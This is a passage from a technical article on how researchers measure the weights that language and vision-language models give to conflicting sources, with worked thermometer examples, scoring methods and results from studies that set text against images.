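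Part of the harm probably comes from models giving up too much of what they already know. An ideal observer keeps its existing log-odds in full and adds the report's contribution to them. Kawada and Kellis measured how much of a model's initial preference between the suggested and correct answers remained in its final preference. An ideal observer would score 1, and the nine models scored between 0.20 and 0.65.

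For someone deciding whether to connect a model to such a source, the losses are smaller than these figures suggest. When the source was right 80 per cent of the time and otherwise gave near misses, always consulting it lowered the models' accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting it only where it helps. Never consulting it lowered accuracy by between 18 and 35 points. The calculation covers problems of intermediate difficulty and assumes that all levels of competence are equally common.

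## From a model's answers to a weight and a score

Suppose a greenhouse has two thermometers. Source A reads 20 degrees with a standard error of 2 degrees, meaning its readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 2. Source B reads 26 degrees with a standard error of 4. A prompt gives a language model these four figures, adds that the thermometers hang side by side, are right on average and err independently, and asks for the temperature. The inverse-variance rule gives A a weight of 16/(4 + 16) = 0.8, so the ideal answer is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 26 = 21.2 degrees.

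The model answers 22.4, which is 3.6 degrees below B's reading. The two readings are 6 degrees apart, so the model seems to have given A a weight of 3.6/6 = 0.6. If it always weights these thermometers this way, the variance of its errors is 0.6² × 4 + 0.4² × 16 = 4.0, compared with 3.2 for the ideal observer. A alone also has an error variance of 4.0, so the model would do equally well by ignoring B.

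One answer is not enough to establish that the model's weight is 0.6. The experimenter has to rule out the possibility that the model misread a figure, favoured whichever thermometer came first, or would answer differently if asked again.

### Running the experiment

The experiment begins with single-cue trials, in which the model sees only one thermometer. If the readings are typed numbers, these trials mainly check that the model repeats the number and doesn't shift it towards a more usual greenhouse temperature. They matter more when a reading comes as a chart or a photograph, because the model then adds errors of its own. If its errors in reading B's dial have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the variance of B as the model sees it is 16 + 9 = 25, and the ideal weight of A rises from 0.8 to 0.86. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) describes a way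 to make such errors unimportant. The experimenter adds random noise of known size to the cues, making it much larger than the observer's own errors, and calculates the ideal weights from the added noise. This assumes that the noise doesn't also change how the observer combines the cues.

Next, the experimenter pairs every standard error of A with every standard error of B. With only one pair, a model that gives a weight of 0.8 to whichever source it reads first could look ideal. The full set also includes pairs such as 2 and 4, and 4 and 8, which have different figures but the same ideal weights. Barua and colleagues crossed six levels of damage to a text with six levels of blur in an image. They fitted their weights to the 11 combinations in which at most one cue was degraded, and tested them on other examples in the remaining 25. This is a harder test than fitting all 36, because the weights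 have to predict answers to combinations that were not used to fit them.

The conflicts should go in both directions, because a biased reading can look like a wrong weight. If the prompt shows A as a photograph of a dial and the model reads it as 21.5, it will answer 22.4 even with ideal weights (0.8 × 21.5 + 0.2 × 26). Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, gives the formula for the bias that would completely hide the effect of the second cue. In this example, that bias is −1.5 degrees. A model with ideal weights that reads A as 18.5 answers 20, as if it had read A correctly and ignored B.

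Moving B to the other side of A solves the problem. When B reads 14, a model that gives A a weight of 0.6 answers 17.6, while a model with ideal weights that reads A as 21.5 answers 20. As B goes from 14 to 26, the first model's answer rises by 4.8 degrees and the second's by 2.4. Dividing each rise by the 12-degree change in B gives B a weight of 0.4 in the first model and 0.2 in the second. The constant misreading of A cancels because it shifts both of the second model's answers equally.

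For experiments with people, Scarfe repeats the advice that a conflict should be 1 to 1.5 just-noticeable differences and never more than 2. (A just-noticeable difference is √2 times the standard deviation of a single estimate.) *Learning new perceptual skills* uses 1.5, as a compromise between a conflict large enough to measure and one too small to be obvious. A language model reads the values as numbers, such as "20" and "26", so it can detect a conflict of any size. The conflict should instead be judged by whether errors of the stated size could plausibly have produced it. The difference between these two thermometers' readings has a standard deviation of √(4 + 16), or about 4.5 degrees, so a gap of 6 is unremarkable, but a gap of 20 would suggest that one of them is broken.

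The order and wording of the reports can matter as much as their content. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found that the order of presentation changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 percentage points and InternVL3.5-14B's by 39 points in the opposite direction. The experimenter should therefore put the better source first in half the trials and second in the rest, and balance labels such as "A" and "B" in the same way. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) randomized the order of reports. To check whether wording mattered, it used a single sentence pattern for half of its test items and six patterns with the same meaning for the other half.

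Each question should normally go into a new conversation, because earlier answers may influence later ones. Zhang and colleagues also separated questions about which source was more reliable from questions about what to believe, since answering the first might prompt a model to use that information when answering the second. BayesBench, from *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, leaves earlier trials in the prompt because it also measures how they affect later estimates.

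Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the experimenter has to ask the same question many times. Guo and colleagues collected 500 answers per question and condition from two models and 200 from a third. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the log-odds estimated from n samples have a standard error of about 2/√n, and a change between two conditions has a standard error √2 times as large. The standard error of the change is therefore about 0.13 with 500 samples per condition, but 0.63 with 20, which is larger than the 0.41 that a source that is right 60 per cent of the time should contribute.

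### Estimating the weight from numbers

The simplest estimator is the share of the conflict by which the answer moves. If the sources say x_A and x_B and the model answers y, then

weight of A = (x_B − y)/(x_B − x_A)

This method needs only a numerical answer, but it is sensitive to noise when the readings are close together. An error of 0.6 degrees in the answer changes the calculated weight by 0.1 when the readings are 6 degrees apart and by 0.6 when they are 1 degree apart.

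Research on how people take advice uses the same ratio. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − initial estimate)/(advice − initial estimate)

In the greenhouse, if a model answers 20 after seeing only A, then answers 22.4 after receiving B's 26 as advice, the weight of advice is 2.4/6 = 0.4, when it should be 0.2. In the first experiment of *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, 50 people gave advice an average weight of 0.24. The ratio was undefined in 0.67 per cent of cases because the advice matched the initial estimate. In another 2.67 per cent it fell below 0 or above 1, and the researchers followed common practice and replaced it with the nearer limit. This truncation can bias the average. If a model ignores advice but its answers vary at random, some ratios are negative and some positive,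 and setting the negative ones to zero leaves a positive average.

Pooling the trials avoids much of this trouble. Let d be the gap between the advice and the initial estimate on each trial, and m the distance the answer moves towards the advice. The weight that fits all the trials best by least squares is

w = Σ d m / Σ d²

As *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes, this is an average of the separate ratios m/d, with each ratio counting in proportion to d². Trials with tiny gaps, whose ratios are mostly noise, then have almost no influence, so nobody has to discard them. In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) replace the ratios with a regression.

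A regression for the two thermometers uses many conflicts of different sizes and fits

y = c + β_A x_A + β_B x_B

The constant c absorbs any fixed misreading. The two coefficients don't have to add up to one, which lets them account for a pull the model may have towards a default answer. Suppose a model gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4, then moves its answer a fifth of the way towards 15 degrees. The coefficients are then 0.48 and 0.32. Their total of 0.8 shows the size of the pull, and A's share of that total is still 0.6. *Same Answer, Different Future* relies on a similar property when it expresses the weight of old evidence as a number of new observations. If a model compresses all its answers towards the middle, both slopes shrink by the same factor, which cancels from their ratio.

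BayesBench replaces x_A and x_B with the model's answers to each cue alone and fits a single weight between 0 and 1. Because these answers include any misreading of the cues, the fit isolates how the model combines them. But the fit can determine the weight only as far as the two single-cue answers differ, so if a model reads the text and the image equally well, almost any weight fits.

### Estimating the weight from choices and probabilities

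Some models give poor numerical estimates but can still make comparisons. The experimenter can ask whether the greenhouse is warmer than 21 degrees, then 22, then 23, and find the temperature at which the model answers yes half the time. If this point of indifference is 22.4 degrees, the weight of A is again 0.6. This method requires only sampled choices. A model that calculates the same estimate every time will switch abruptly from yes to no between two temperatures, so the temperatures have to be close together. If they are 1 degree apart, the midpoint may be wrong by half a degree, which changes the weight by 0.08.

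Landy and colleagues point out that comparing a conflicting object with a consistent one, as perception experiments usually do, can hide the effect of a prior or an overlooked cue. If people see everything as flatter than it is, both objects look equally flattened, and the point at which people judge them equal doesn't move. A stated temperature is a better standard of comparison for a language model because it isn't subject to the same bias as the estimate.

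Zhang and colleagues use a cruder measure based on choices. They swap the track records of two conflicting sources and record the change in the percentage of choices for one of the answers. This shows whether track records influence the model but, like a count of how often the model chooses each source's answer, it doesn't yield a weight.

If the model provides probabilities, the experimenter can work with log-odds. Suppose the greenhouse's thermostat has only two settings, 20 and 26 degrees, and both are equally likely. With Gaussian errors, a reading x with variance σ² changes the log-odds of 20 against 26 by

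((x − 26)² − (x − 20)²)/(2σ²)

A's reading of 20 contributes 36/8 = 4.5. B's reading of 26 contributes −36/32 = −1.125. (The sizes are in the ratio 4 to 1, like the weights 0.8 and 0.2.) The ideal log-odds are therefore 3.375, or a probability of 0.967 that the setting is 20. If a model says 0.9, its log-odds are only 2.2. It may have counted A at 74 per cent of its proper strength, or B at about twice its proper strength, and this answer alone cannot show which. With several reliabilities for each source, the experimenter can separate the two by fitting

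log-odds of the answer = β₀ × prior log-odds + β_A e_A + β_B e_B

where e_A and e_B are the contributions of the two reports. All three coefficients are 1 for an ideal observer. Shao and colleagues calculate the contributions from the probabilities in the prompt, so their coefficients measure departures from the stated facts, whereas Barua and colleagues derive them from the model's answers to each cue alone. The coefficients describe a model well only if the formula fits. In two of the four commercial models that Shao and colleagues tested, the answers typically missed the fitted values by 0.3 to 0.5 in log-odds, and they treat those coefficients as summaries only.

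Anyone can inspect the internal numbers of an open-weight model, so researchers can read the probabilities directly from its predictions of the next token (a word or word fragment). Barua and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens of each candidate answer, because longer answers would otherwise seem less likely. *Same Answer, Different Future* uses a reading only if the permitted answers have a combined probability of at least 0.3. If nearly all the probability is on other words, the ratio between two permitted answers means little.

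Token probabilities are less useful for a model that reasons in writing first, because by the time it answers it has usually stated its conclusion. Guo and colleagues therefore let the model reason afresh each time and count its final answers. If k out of n answers favour an option, they estimate its log-odds as

log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½))

Adding a half to each count keeps the log-odds finite when the answers are unanimous, but it also limits them to 6.9 for 500 answers. If the model already gives an answer 99 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of 4.6, a hint towards that answer can raise the measured log-odds by at most 2.3.

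Comparing the share of sampled answers with an ideal probability assumes that the model's answers vary in proportion to its confidence. An ideal observer's answers would not. If it had to choose a thermostat setting and gave 20 a probability of 97 per cent, it would pick 20 every time, not 97 per cent of the time. Shao and colleagues asked the model to state a probability, which avoids this assumption and also works with commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities.

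### Turning weights into scores

A weight of 0.6 in one condition does not show whether the model responds to reliability, so the table keeps A's standard error at 2 degrees and varies B's. The model in the example gives A more weight as B becomes less reliable, but the increase is smaller than an ideal observer's.

| Standard error of B | Ideal weight of A | Model's weight of A | Ideal error variance | Model's error variance |
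|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 degrees | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 degrees | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Plotting the observed weights against the ideal ones gives a slope of 1/3, so the model adjusts its weights in the right direction but only a third as far as it should. A slope of 0 would mean that its weights did not change with reliability. A slope of 1 is necessary for ideal weighting but not sufficient, because a model with weights of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 would have that slope while giving A 0.2 too much every time. The slope comes out too low if the ideal weights are uncertain, for example because the experimenter ran too few single-cue trials. BayesBench's Bayesian Consistency Score is coarser than a slope, since it counts only whether the weight of prior expectations moves in the right direction.

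*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) instead divides the change in a model's confidence after advice by the change an ideal observer would make. The ratio was 2.58 for advice that opposed the model's first answer and 1.095 for advice that supported it. Both ratios come from trials that hid the first answer from the model, so that a tendency to defend that answer would not affect the results. A single slope fitted to all the advice would not have shown this difference.

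Other scores measure accuracy. One is efficiency, the ideal error variance divided by the model's, which is 3.2/4.0, or 80 per cent, in the last row of the table. BayesBench uses the ratio of typical errors instead of variances, which would be 0.89 here. Both scores compare the model with the best possible performance, which is more informative than checking whether a second source helped. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with advice from artificial advisers, and calculated the best possible use of the advice on every trial. People generally became more accurate as they adapted to different advisers, but they missed much of the available gain, partly because they gave their own judgements too much weight.

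To show that a model gains from combining sources, researchers should compare its error variance when it has both sources with its variance when it has only the source it uses better, as *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* recommends. Suppose one model has an error variance of 4 with text and 16 with images, another has the reverse, and each uses only its better source when given both. Their average variance is 10 with text alone, 10 with images alone and 4 with both, so the averages would suggest a large benefit from combination although neither model combines anything.

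For answers in the form of probabilities, the most useful score is the squared distance from the exact posterior. Let Y be 1 if a claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't, b the probability that an ideal observer gives it, and q the probability that the model reports. A standard measure of error is (q − Y)², the Brier score. Given the information in the prompt, Y is 1 with probability b, and the model has no other information about it. The expected score is therefore

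E[(q − Y)²] = b(q − 1)² + (1 − b)q²

Expanding the squares gives b − 2bq + q². Subtracting and adding b² turns this into

E[(q − Y)²] = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first term is the error that even an ideal observer would make, because the outcome is uncertain. The second is the error that the model could have avoided, and Shao and colleagues use it as their score.

In the greenhouse without the two-setting thermostat, an ideal observer with no prior expectation gives a probability of 0.157 that the temperature is above 23 degrees. Suppose the model, which estimates 22.4 degrees, gives 0.369. Its expected Brier score is 0.132 + 0.045 = 0.177, and only the excess of 0.045 comes from its error. An experimenter who knows b can calculate that excess exactly from one answer. Someone who knew only the outcomes would need about 50 such questions to detect it at two standard errors, and more than 5,000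 if the model were wrong by 0.02 instead of 0.21.

The identity is useful even when b is unknown, as it usually is for real questions. If the same model answers the same questions under two prompts, subtracting one average Brier score from the other cancels the b(1 − b) terms, which are equal. The difference estimates which prompt brings the model closer to the ideal, and by how much.

### When a wrong weight costs little

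Small errors in a weight do little harm. If w is the model's weight for A and w* the ideal one, the variance of the model's errors is

ideal variance + (w − w*)²(σ_A² + σ_B²)

In the greenhouse example, a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.8 raises the variance from 3.2 to 3.4, or by 6 per cent. Doubling the error in the weight quadruples the increase, so a weight of 0.6 raises the variance by 25 per cent. The formula also implies that a model would do better to ignore the weaker source if it gives that source more than twice its ideal weight. The model in the example is exactly at this limit, since it gives B a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

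The same error in a weight raises the variance more when one source is much less reliable than the other. If both standard errors are 2, a weight that is wrong by 0.1 raises the variance by 4 per cent. If they are 1 and 10, the best weight for the weaker source is only about 0.01, and giving it 0.1 raises the variance from 0.99 to 1.81. A wrong weight may not change a yes-or-no decision. Any weight above 0.5 for A puts the estimated greenhouse temperature below 23 degrees, so a model that only has to decide whether to open the windows at 23 will make the right decision.

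This makes accuracy a poor guide to how a model combines evidence. Jones remarks that with only two cues, an experiment could show that people are not ideal only if their strategy were very poor or the measurement unusually precise. Scarfe notes that in Ernst and Banks's experiment, only the condition with 133 per cent noise clearly separates an ideal observer from someone who just uses the better sense. Weights alone aren't enough either, because a model that switches between cues can produce the same weights as one that combines them.

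### What a sound benchmark must contain

Every item in a benchmark needs an ideal answer that the model could in principle work out. The prompt must therefore include the prior, how reliable each source is, how it errs, and whether the sources err independently and describe the same thing. Shao and colleagues generate their items from a known random process and disclose all its probabilities, so they can calculate the exact posterior for every possible pattern of reports.

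When a prompt states the standard errors, a model may recognize a textbook problem and apply the inverse-variance rule as arithmetic, which reveals little about what it does when they aren't given. The benchmark should also include items in which the model has to infer each thermometer's reliability, for instance from twenty of its past readings alongside the true temperatures. The experimenter can still calculate the ideal answer from the same data.

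The items should cover several levels of reliability and include conflicts in both directions, with single-cue versions in the same format. Some items should have equally reliable sources, because these offer the largest gain in precision from combining sources and expose any fixed preference for one of them. Jones also notes that nearly every plausible strategy then calls for equal weights, so the ideal depends less on the experimenter's assumptions. Researchers should report weights and accuracy separately. BayesBench averages accuracy, efficiency and consistency into one number, which makes models easy to rank but lets a strength in one offset a weakness in another.

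Researchers also need to compare the results with those expected from simpler strategies, such as always following the better source, averaging the sources equally or switching between them. Scarfe recommends simulating the whole experiment in advance, with artificial observers that follow each strategy, to check whether the planned number of trials is enough to distinguish the strategies. This is easy for a test of language models, since a short program can answer the same items using each strategy.

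Answers to the same item are not independent, so five hundred answers about one greenhouse provide much information about that prompt but little about others. Shao and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole items, keeping all the models' answers to each item together. They registered their two main tests before collecting the data and archived all 57,600 responses from commercial models, since companies may change or withdraw those models. When a model refused or gave an unusable answer, they scored it as though it had repeated the prior and flagged the case. This happened only 11 times, but in a benchmark with more refusals, leaving such items out could reward a model for avoiding the hard ones.

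## Experiments that set text against images

Vision-language models, which take images and text, are well suited to the perception researchers' method. An experimenter can blur a picture, much as Ernst and Banks added noise to the image of a bar, and pair it with text that contradicts it. These tests have practical value because the models may rely too heavily on text. Someone who uploads a photograph of a crushed parcel with a delivery note that says "arrived intact" wants the model to rely on the photograph.

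Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave this worry its usual name, "blind faith in text". They collected 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and websites. They gave ten models each question with an image and a passage that supported the right answer, a wrong answer or neither, and warned the models that the text might contain errors. When a model's answer from the image alone differed from its answer from the text alone, they recorded which of the two it gave when it had both. With misleading passages about everyday photographs, the small open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave the text-based answer 86 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 27 per cent and Claude Sonnet 10 per cent.

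The figures vary as much between tasks as between models. Qwen2-VL-7B followed misleading text 3 per cent of the time when identifying a website's brand, 29 per cent on photographs and 70 per cent on mathematical figures. Even 70 per cent may not be too much, since a model that can barely interpret a geometry diagram should rely on the text. Deng and colleagues found that models tended to follow the image when they were confident in their image-based answer and unsure of their text-based one, and to follow the text when the opposite was true. Three later experiments measured how much the models could get from each cue alone, which made it possible to compare their reliance on text with an ideal.

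### The same stimulus as text and as an image

BayesBench, the benchmark from *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, has four estimation tasks. The model estimates the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The conversation task uses only text. In the other three, the model receives the stimulus as an image, as text, or as both. The text versions draw the lines with keyboard characters and describe the path in words.

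The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick. They asked for a number without any reasoning and switched reasoning off where they could, though in GPT-5 Mini they could only turn it down.

This design has no deliberate conflict, because both versions show the same stimulus. They disagree only when a model misreads one of them, so the researchers infer how much weight a model gives each version by comparing its answers when it sees both together with its answers when it sees each alone. This assumes that the model makes the same errors in both cases, which can't be exactly right, because the models picked their words partly at random.

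The benchmark's efficiency ratio avoids this problem by comparing accuracy. The researchers apply the inverse-variance rule to a model's text-only and image-only answers, then divide the typical error of the result by the model's own typical error when it sees both versions. A ratio above 1 means the model did better than the rule. They calculate the ratio in two ways and average the results. The first bases the weights on how much each kind of answer varies, without using the true values, so it doesn't account for consistent mistakes. The second corrects each kind of answer for consistent over- or underestimation and allows for any correlation between the text and image errors.

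GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined text and images inefficiently. The problem was clearest on the winding path. On a scale where 1 is the error of someone who always guesses the middle of the range, its error was 0.01 from the description and 0.2 from the image. Most models found the description harder than the image, and the researchers attribute GPT-5 Mini's near-perfect score to the reasoning they could not switch off. If the two kinds of error are independent, the ideal weight for the image is

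0.01² / (0.01² + 0.2²) = 0.0025

which is almost nothing. GPT-5 Mini did not reduce the image's influence that far. Suppose a model in this position gives the image a weight of 0.1. Its error is then about 0.022, more than twice what it would be if the model ignored the image, and its efficiency ratio is below one half. But 0.022 is still a very small error, so a ranking by accuracy would put this model near the top. The cost is small on this task because the image was only moderately misleading. With a badly wrong image, the same weight would do much more damage.

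Llama-4 Maverick had the opposite result. On all three tasks, it was most accurate with both text and image, and its errors were smaller than those of the supposedly optimal rule. This can happen because the rule is optimal only among linear, unbiased ways of combining the two answers, and a linear rule uses the same weights for every item. Suppose a model's error variance is 1 from text and 9 from images on half the items, and the reverse on the other half. Each cue then has an average variance of 5, so the best fixed weights are equal and give a variance of 2.5. A model that can tell which cue is better for each item and uses only that one has a variance of 1, so its efficiency ratio would be about 1.6 even though it never blends the cues.

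A biased rule can also do better. If true values vary around a known average with a variance of 4, and an unbiased estimate has an error variance of 1, moving every estimate a fifth of the way towards the average lowers its mean squared error to 0.8. The models could learn the usual range of values from the earlier trials in each prompt. A model that sees the picture and the text together may also use one to interpret the other, which no calculation from its two separate answers can do. A random forest, a flexible statistical method, predicted Llama's combined answers from its single-cue answers better than any linear rule did. This suggests that the weights Llama gave the two cues varied from item to item, but it doesn't show what they depended on.

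### The Bayesian Consistency Score

BayesBench's consistency score checks whether the weight of prior expectations, relative to the current stimulus, changes in the right direction. The researchers fit a model's answers with

answer = w_prior × expected value + (1 − w_prior) × stimulus

and repeat the fit after each of five changes to the experiment. They tell the model that the data are noisy and that it should behave like a Bayesian observer, give it the range of the last ten values, blur every image, blur the images more and more as the session goes on, or let it see a longer history of trials. Each change should make an ideal observer rely more on its expectations, either because it knows more about what to expect or because it can see less. The model gains a point if w_prior rises or stays the same and loses a point if it falls. It gets nothing if w_prior exceeds 0.9, since it is then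 practically ignoring the stimulus. Over three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15.

GPT-5 Mini has the highest total, 11.9, ahead of Llama-4 Maverick with 10.9. It can score highest despite its poor efficiency because a model can rely on its expectations at the right times and still give an image too much weight when combining it with text. For the two blur tests, the researchers calculate w_prior from trials with images alone, so those points don't measure how the model combines the two cues.

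The score is also rather generous, because a model gains a point even if it reacts far too little to a change or not at all. Since w_prior can't be negative, a model whose w_prior starts at zero can't lose any points. A good score on one task also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Qwen2.5 VL 32B scored the maximum of 5 on the marker task but −2 on the line-length task. The weights fitted to line-length trials with both cues give more direct evidence, and they show that many of the models relied less on the image when it was blurred.

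### A marker on a ruler

BayesBench degrades only the images. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) varies the reliability of both the image and the text, and makes them disagree by a known amount. The model receives a picture of a line numbered from 0 to 1, with a red marker between 0.15 and 0.85, and has to give the marker's position. The picture has six levels of clarity, and the marker ranges from a small dot to a smear 80 pixels wide in heavy noise, on a picture 448 pixels across. A sentence also gives the position, either exactly or as an interval such as "between 0.44 and 0.56". The sentence has six levels of precision, and the widest interval covers half the line.

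Crossing the two sets of levels gives 36 combinations, and six open models answered 250 questions for each. The middle of the interval was equal to the position in the image or differed from it by 0.05 or 0.10 in either direction. The prompt said that both sources described the same marker. Xie and Alanwar estimated the weight of the image by regressing the answers on the two positions. They derived the ideal weights from each model's errors in 200 single-cue trials per level.

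The ideal depends on what the interval means. The usual inverse-variance rule treats the sentence as a Gaussian cue, so the middle of the interval is the most likely value and values outside the interval are possible but less likely. Taken literally, though, "between 0.44 and 0.56" rules out everything outside the interval and doesn't favour the middle. Suppose the image indicates 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The Gaussian rule gives the image a weight of 0.75 and produces an answer of 0.425, which is outside the interval. An observer who takes the sentence literally answers about 0.447, just inside it. If the image had indicated a position well inside the interval, the literal observer would have kept to that position instead of moving towards the middle. Xie and Alanwar therefore compared the models with both ideals. The difference matters a good deal in their experiment, because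 the position in the image lay outside the interval on 39 per cent of the conflict trials.

The table gives the slope of the observed weights against the ideal weights. An ideal observer would have a slope of 1. The last column comes from a version of the prompt without the instruction to combine the sources.

| Model | Gaussian ideal | Literal (uniform) ideal | Literal ideal, no instruction to combine |
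|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

All six models gave the image more weight when it was relatively more reliable. Two of them look nearly ideal by the Gaussian standard, but none does by the literal one. The two models with the lowest slopes were also the worst at reading the ruler. The instruction to combine the sources doesn't explain the models' sensitivity to reliability, since four of the five models tested without it had slightly or clearly higher slopes.

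The weights are averages, and the individual answers look less like blending. Depending on the model, between 39 and 78 per cent of answers were exactly the middle of the stated interval. Some of these answers are right, since one sentence in six gives an exact position. But when the cues differ by 0.10, a model that blended them with a weight of 0.3 on the image would move its answer about 0.03 away from the middle each time. Often the model instead switched between the cues, copying the middle on most trials and reading the image on the rest.

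Some errors favoured the image over the text. When a clean image was paired with a sentence that used the word "exactly", Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70. An observer who took that word literally would have given the image no weight.

Without the ruler, the models' average errors in reading the image rose to between 0.07 and 0.55, depending on the model and the noise. Five models then gave the image average weights of 0 to 0.07, when the ideal weights were 0.02 to 0.20. They were right to rely on the image very little, but they mostly discarded the useful information that remained in it.

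### Adding text and image evidence

Barua and colleagues tested a broader task than estimating positions on a line. They used 2,765 ordinary questions about documents, photographs and street scenes, such as what number is on an invoice or what colour a traffic light is. Each question comes with an image that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. They took most of the passages from Deng and colleagues and had Gemini 3 Flash write the rest.

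Their model of the combination follows from Bayes' rule. Let t be the passage, v the image, and a_T and a_V the answers that they support. The log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer, given both cues, are

s_J = log(P(t, v | a_T) / P(t, v | a_V)) + π₀

where π₀ is the model's log-odds before it sees either cue. If the passage and the image are independent evidence once the answer is fixed, each joint probability is a product, and the logarithm splits into two parts:

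s_J = e_T + e_V + π₀

Here e_T = log(P(t | a_T) / P(t | a_V)) is the evidence from the passage, and e_V is the corresponding quantity for the image. As in the earlier grey-sky example, both come from single-cue trials: each is the model's log-odds with that cue alone, minus π₀. To describe models that depart from this ideal observer, Barua and colleagues add a weight for each cue:

s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

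The text weight β_T and the image weight β_V are the only fitted parameters. Their ratio, β_T/β_V, is called the integration bias. A ratio above 1 means that the model gives text evidence more weight than image evidence, relative to the effect each has alone.

Their grid paired images blurred by up to 32 pixels with passages in which random words replaced between none and all of the original ones. Preferences moved smoothly towards whichever cue was less damaged. On scanned documents, where small print soon becomes illegible, mild blur moved Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the passage's. Its preferences changed more gradually on photographs.

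They fitted the weights on questions with at most one cue damaged and tested them on new questions with both damaged. The table gives R² for their rule and four alternatives, averaged over the three sets of questions. R² is the share of the variation in the models' log-odds that a rule predicts.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever cue gives the more confident answer | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
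| Add both cues at full weight | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| One weight per cue | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| One weight per cue, plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| One weight per cue, plus a free prior weight and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The first rule is a form of switching, and it predicts much worse than the weighted sum. The second is the ideal observer, so its poor predictions show that the models depart from the ideal. Barua and colleagues also tested an interaction, in which the weight of the passage can depend on the strength of the image's evidence, as it might if a clear photograph led the model to give less weight to a passage that contradicted it. Adding the interaction made almost no difference. A random forest, which can capture more complicated patterns, improved R² by at most 0.015 in a separate comparison where the fit included every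 combination of damage.

The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out part of the image instead of blurring it, and rewrote the passages so that they remained fluent but supported their answer less and less. In one example, the passage first says that a skier's skis clearly show the brand name Rossignol. Later versions mention partial lettering, then traditional French equipment, and finally no brand at all. The researchers measured the evidence from each new cue alone but kept the old weights. The predictions were almost as good as with newly fitted weights, with R² at most 0.021 lower. When they fitted new weights, the integration bias changed by less than 10 per cent in every case, including for three larger models from the same families. This is the best evidence that the weights reflect the model and the type of question and aren't by-products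 of blur and scrambled words.

These log-odds come from the probabilities of candidate answers, so they may not match the answers a model would give. As a check, the researchers turned some of the questions into multiple-choice items and let the models reason before answering. They kept the cases, about three quarters of the total, in which a model chose the same answer after they swapped the option letters. These choices agreed with the log-odds 75 to 82 per cent of the time, and agreement was higher when the log-odds were large.

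### Following the text while favouring the image

In each term, the evidence is how far a cue moves the model on its own, and the weight is how much of that effect remains when the other cue is present. A model may therefore follow the text either because the text alone moves it much further than the image alone does, or because it gives text more weight than images when it combines them.

Qwen3.5-4B shows the difference. The table gives its average evidence from undamaged cues, in log-odds, with the fitted weights.

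| Questions about | Text evidence | Text weight | Image evidence | Image weight | Text contribution | Image contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4.36 | 0.54 | 3.03 | 0.82 | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| Photographs | 6.13 | 0.43 | 3.01 | 0.76 | 2.61 | 2.28 |
| Street and other real-world scenes | 4.77 | 0.48 | 1.65 | 0.71 | 2.27 | 1.17 |

Qwen3.5-4B gives image evidence more weight than text evidence in every row. On documents, this makes the image's contribution slightly larger than the text's. On the real-world scenes, the image provides so little evidence that the text contributes almost twice as much, despite its lower weight. Counting answers alone would misleadingly suggest that the model gives more weight to images in documents and to text elsewhere.

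The other models fit the same account. With undamaged cues, text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as image evidence for every model and type of question. This is unsurprising, because the passage states its answer, whereas the model has to work out the answer from the image. Gemma3-4B followed the text more than Qwen3.5-4B did, but its integration bias was only 0.96 to 1.27. GLM-4.6V-Flash, like Qwen3.5-4B, clearly favoured images, with a bias of 0.56 to 0.65. Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" results largely from stronger text evidence, whose effect the weights can then increase or offset.

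Taken at face value, an average of 6.13 means that one short passage multiplies the odds of its answer by more than 450. The experiment doesn't specify how often such passages are right, so we can't infer that the models' trust in text is reasonable.

The distinction between evidence and weight affects how to fix the problem. A model that is too easily convinced by text needs to become more sceptical of text even when it has no image, while one with a high integration bias needs to change only how it combines text and image. Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, including some with misleading or irrelevant passages, and its accuracy on photographs with misleading text rose from 29 to 71 per cent. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model had become more sceptical of text in general or had changed how it combined text with images.

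### Related tests

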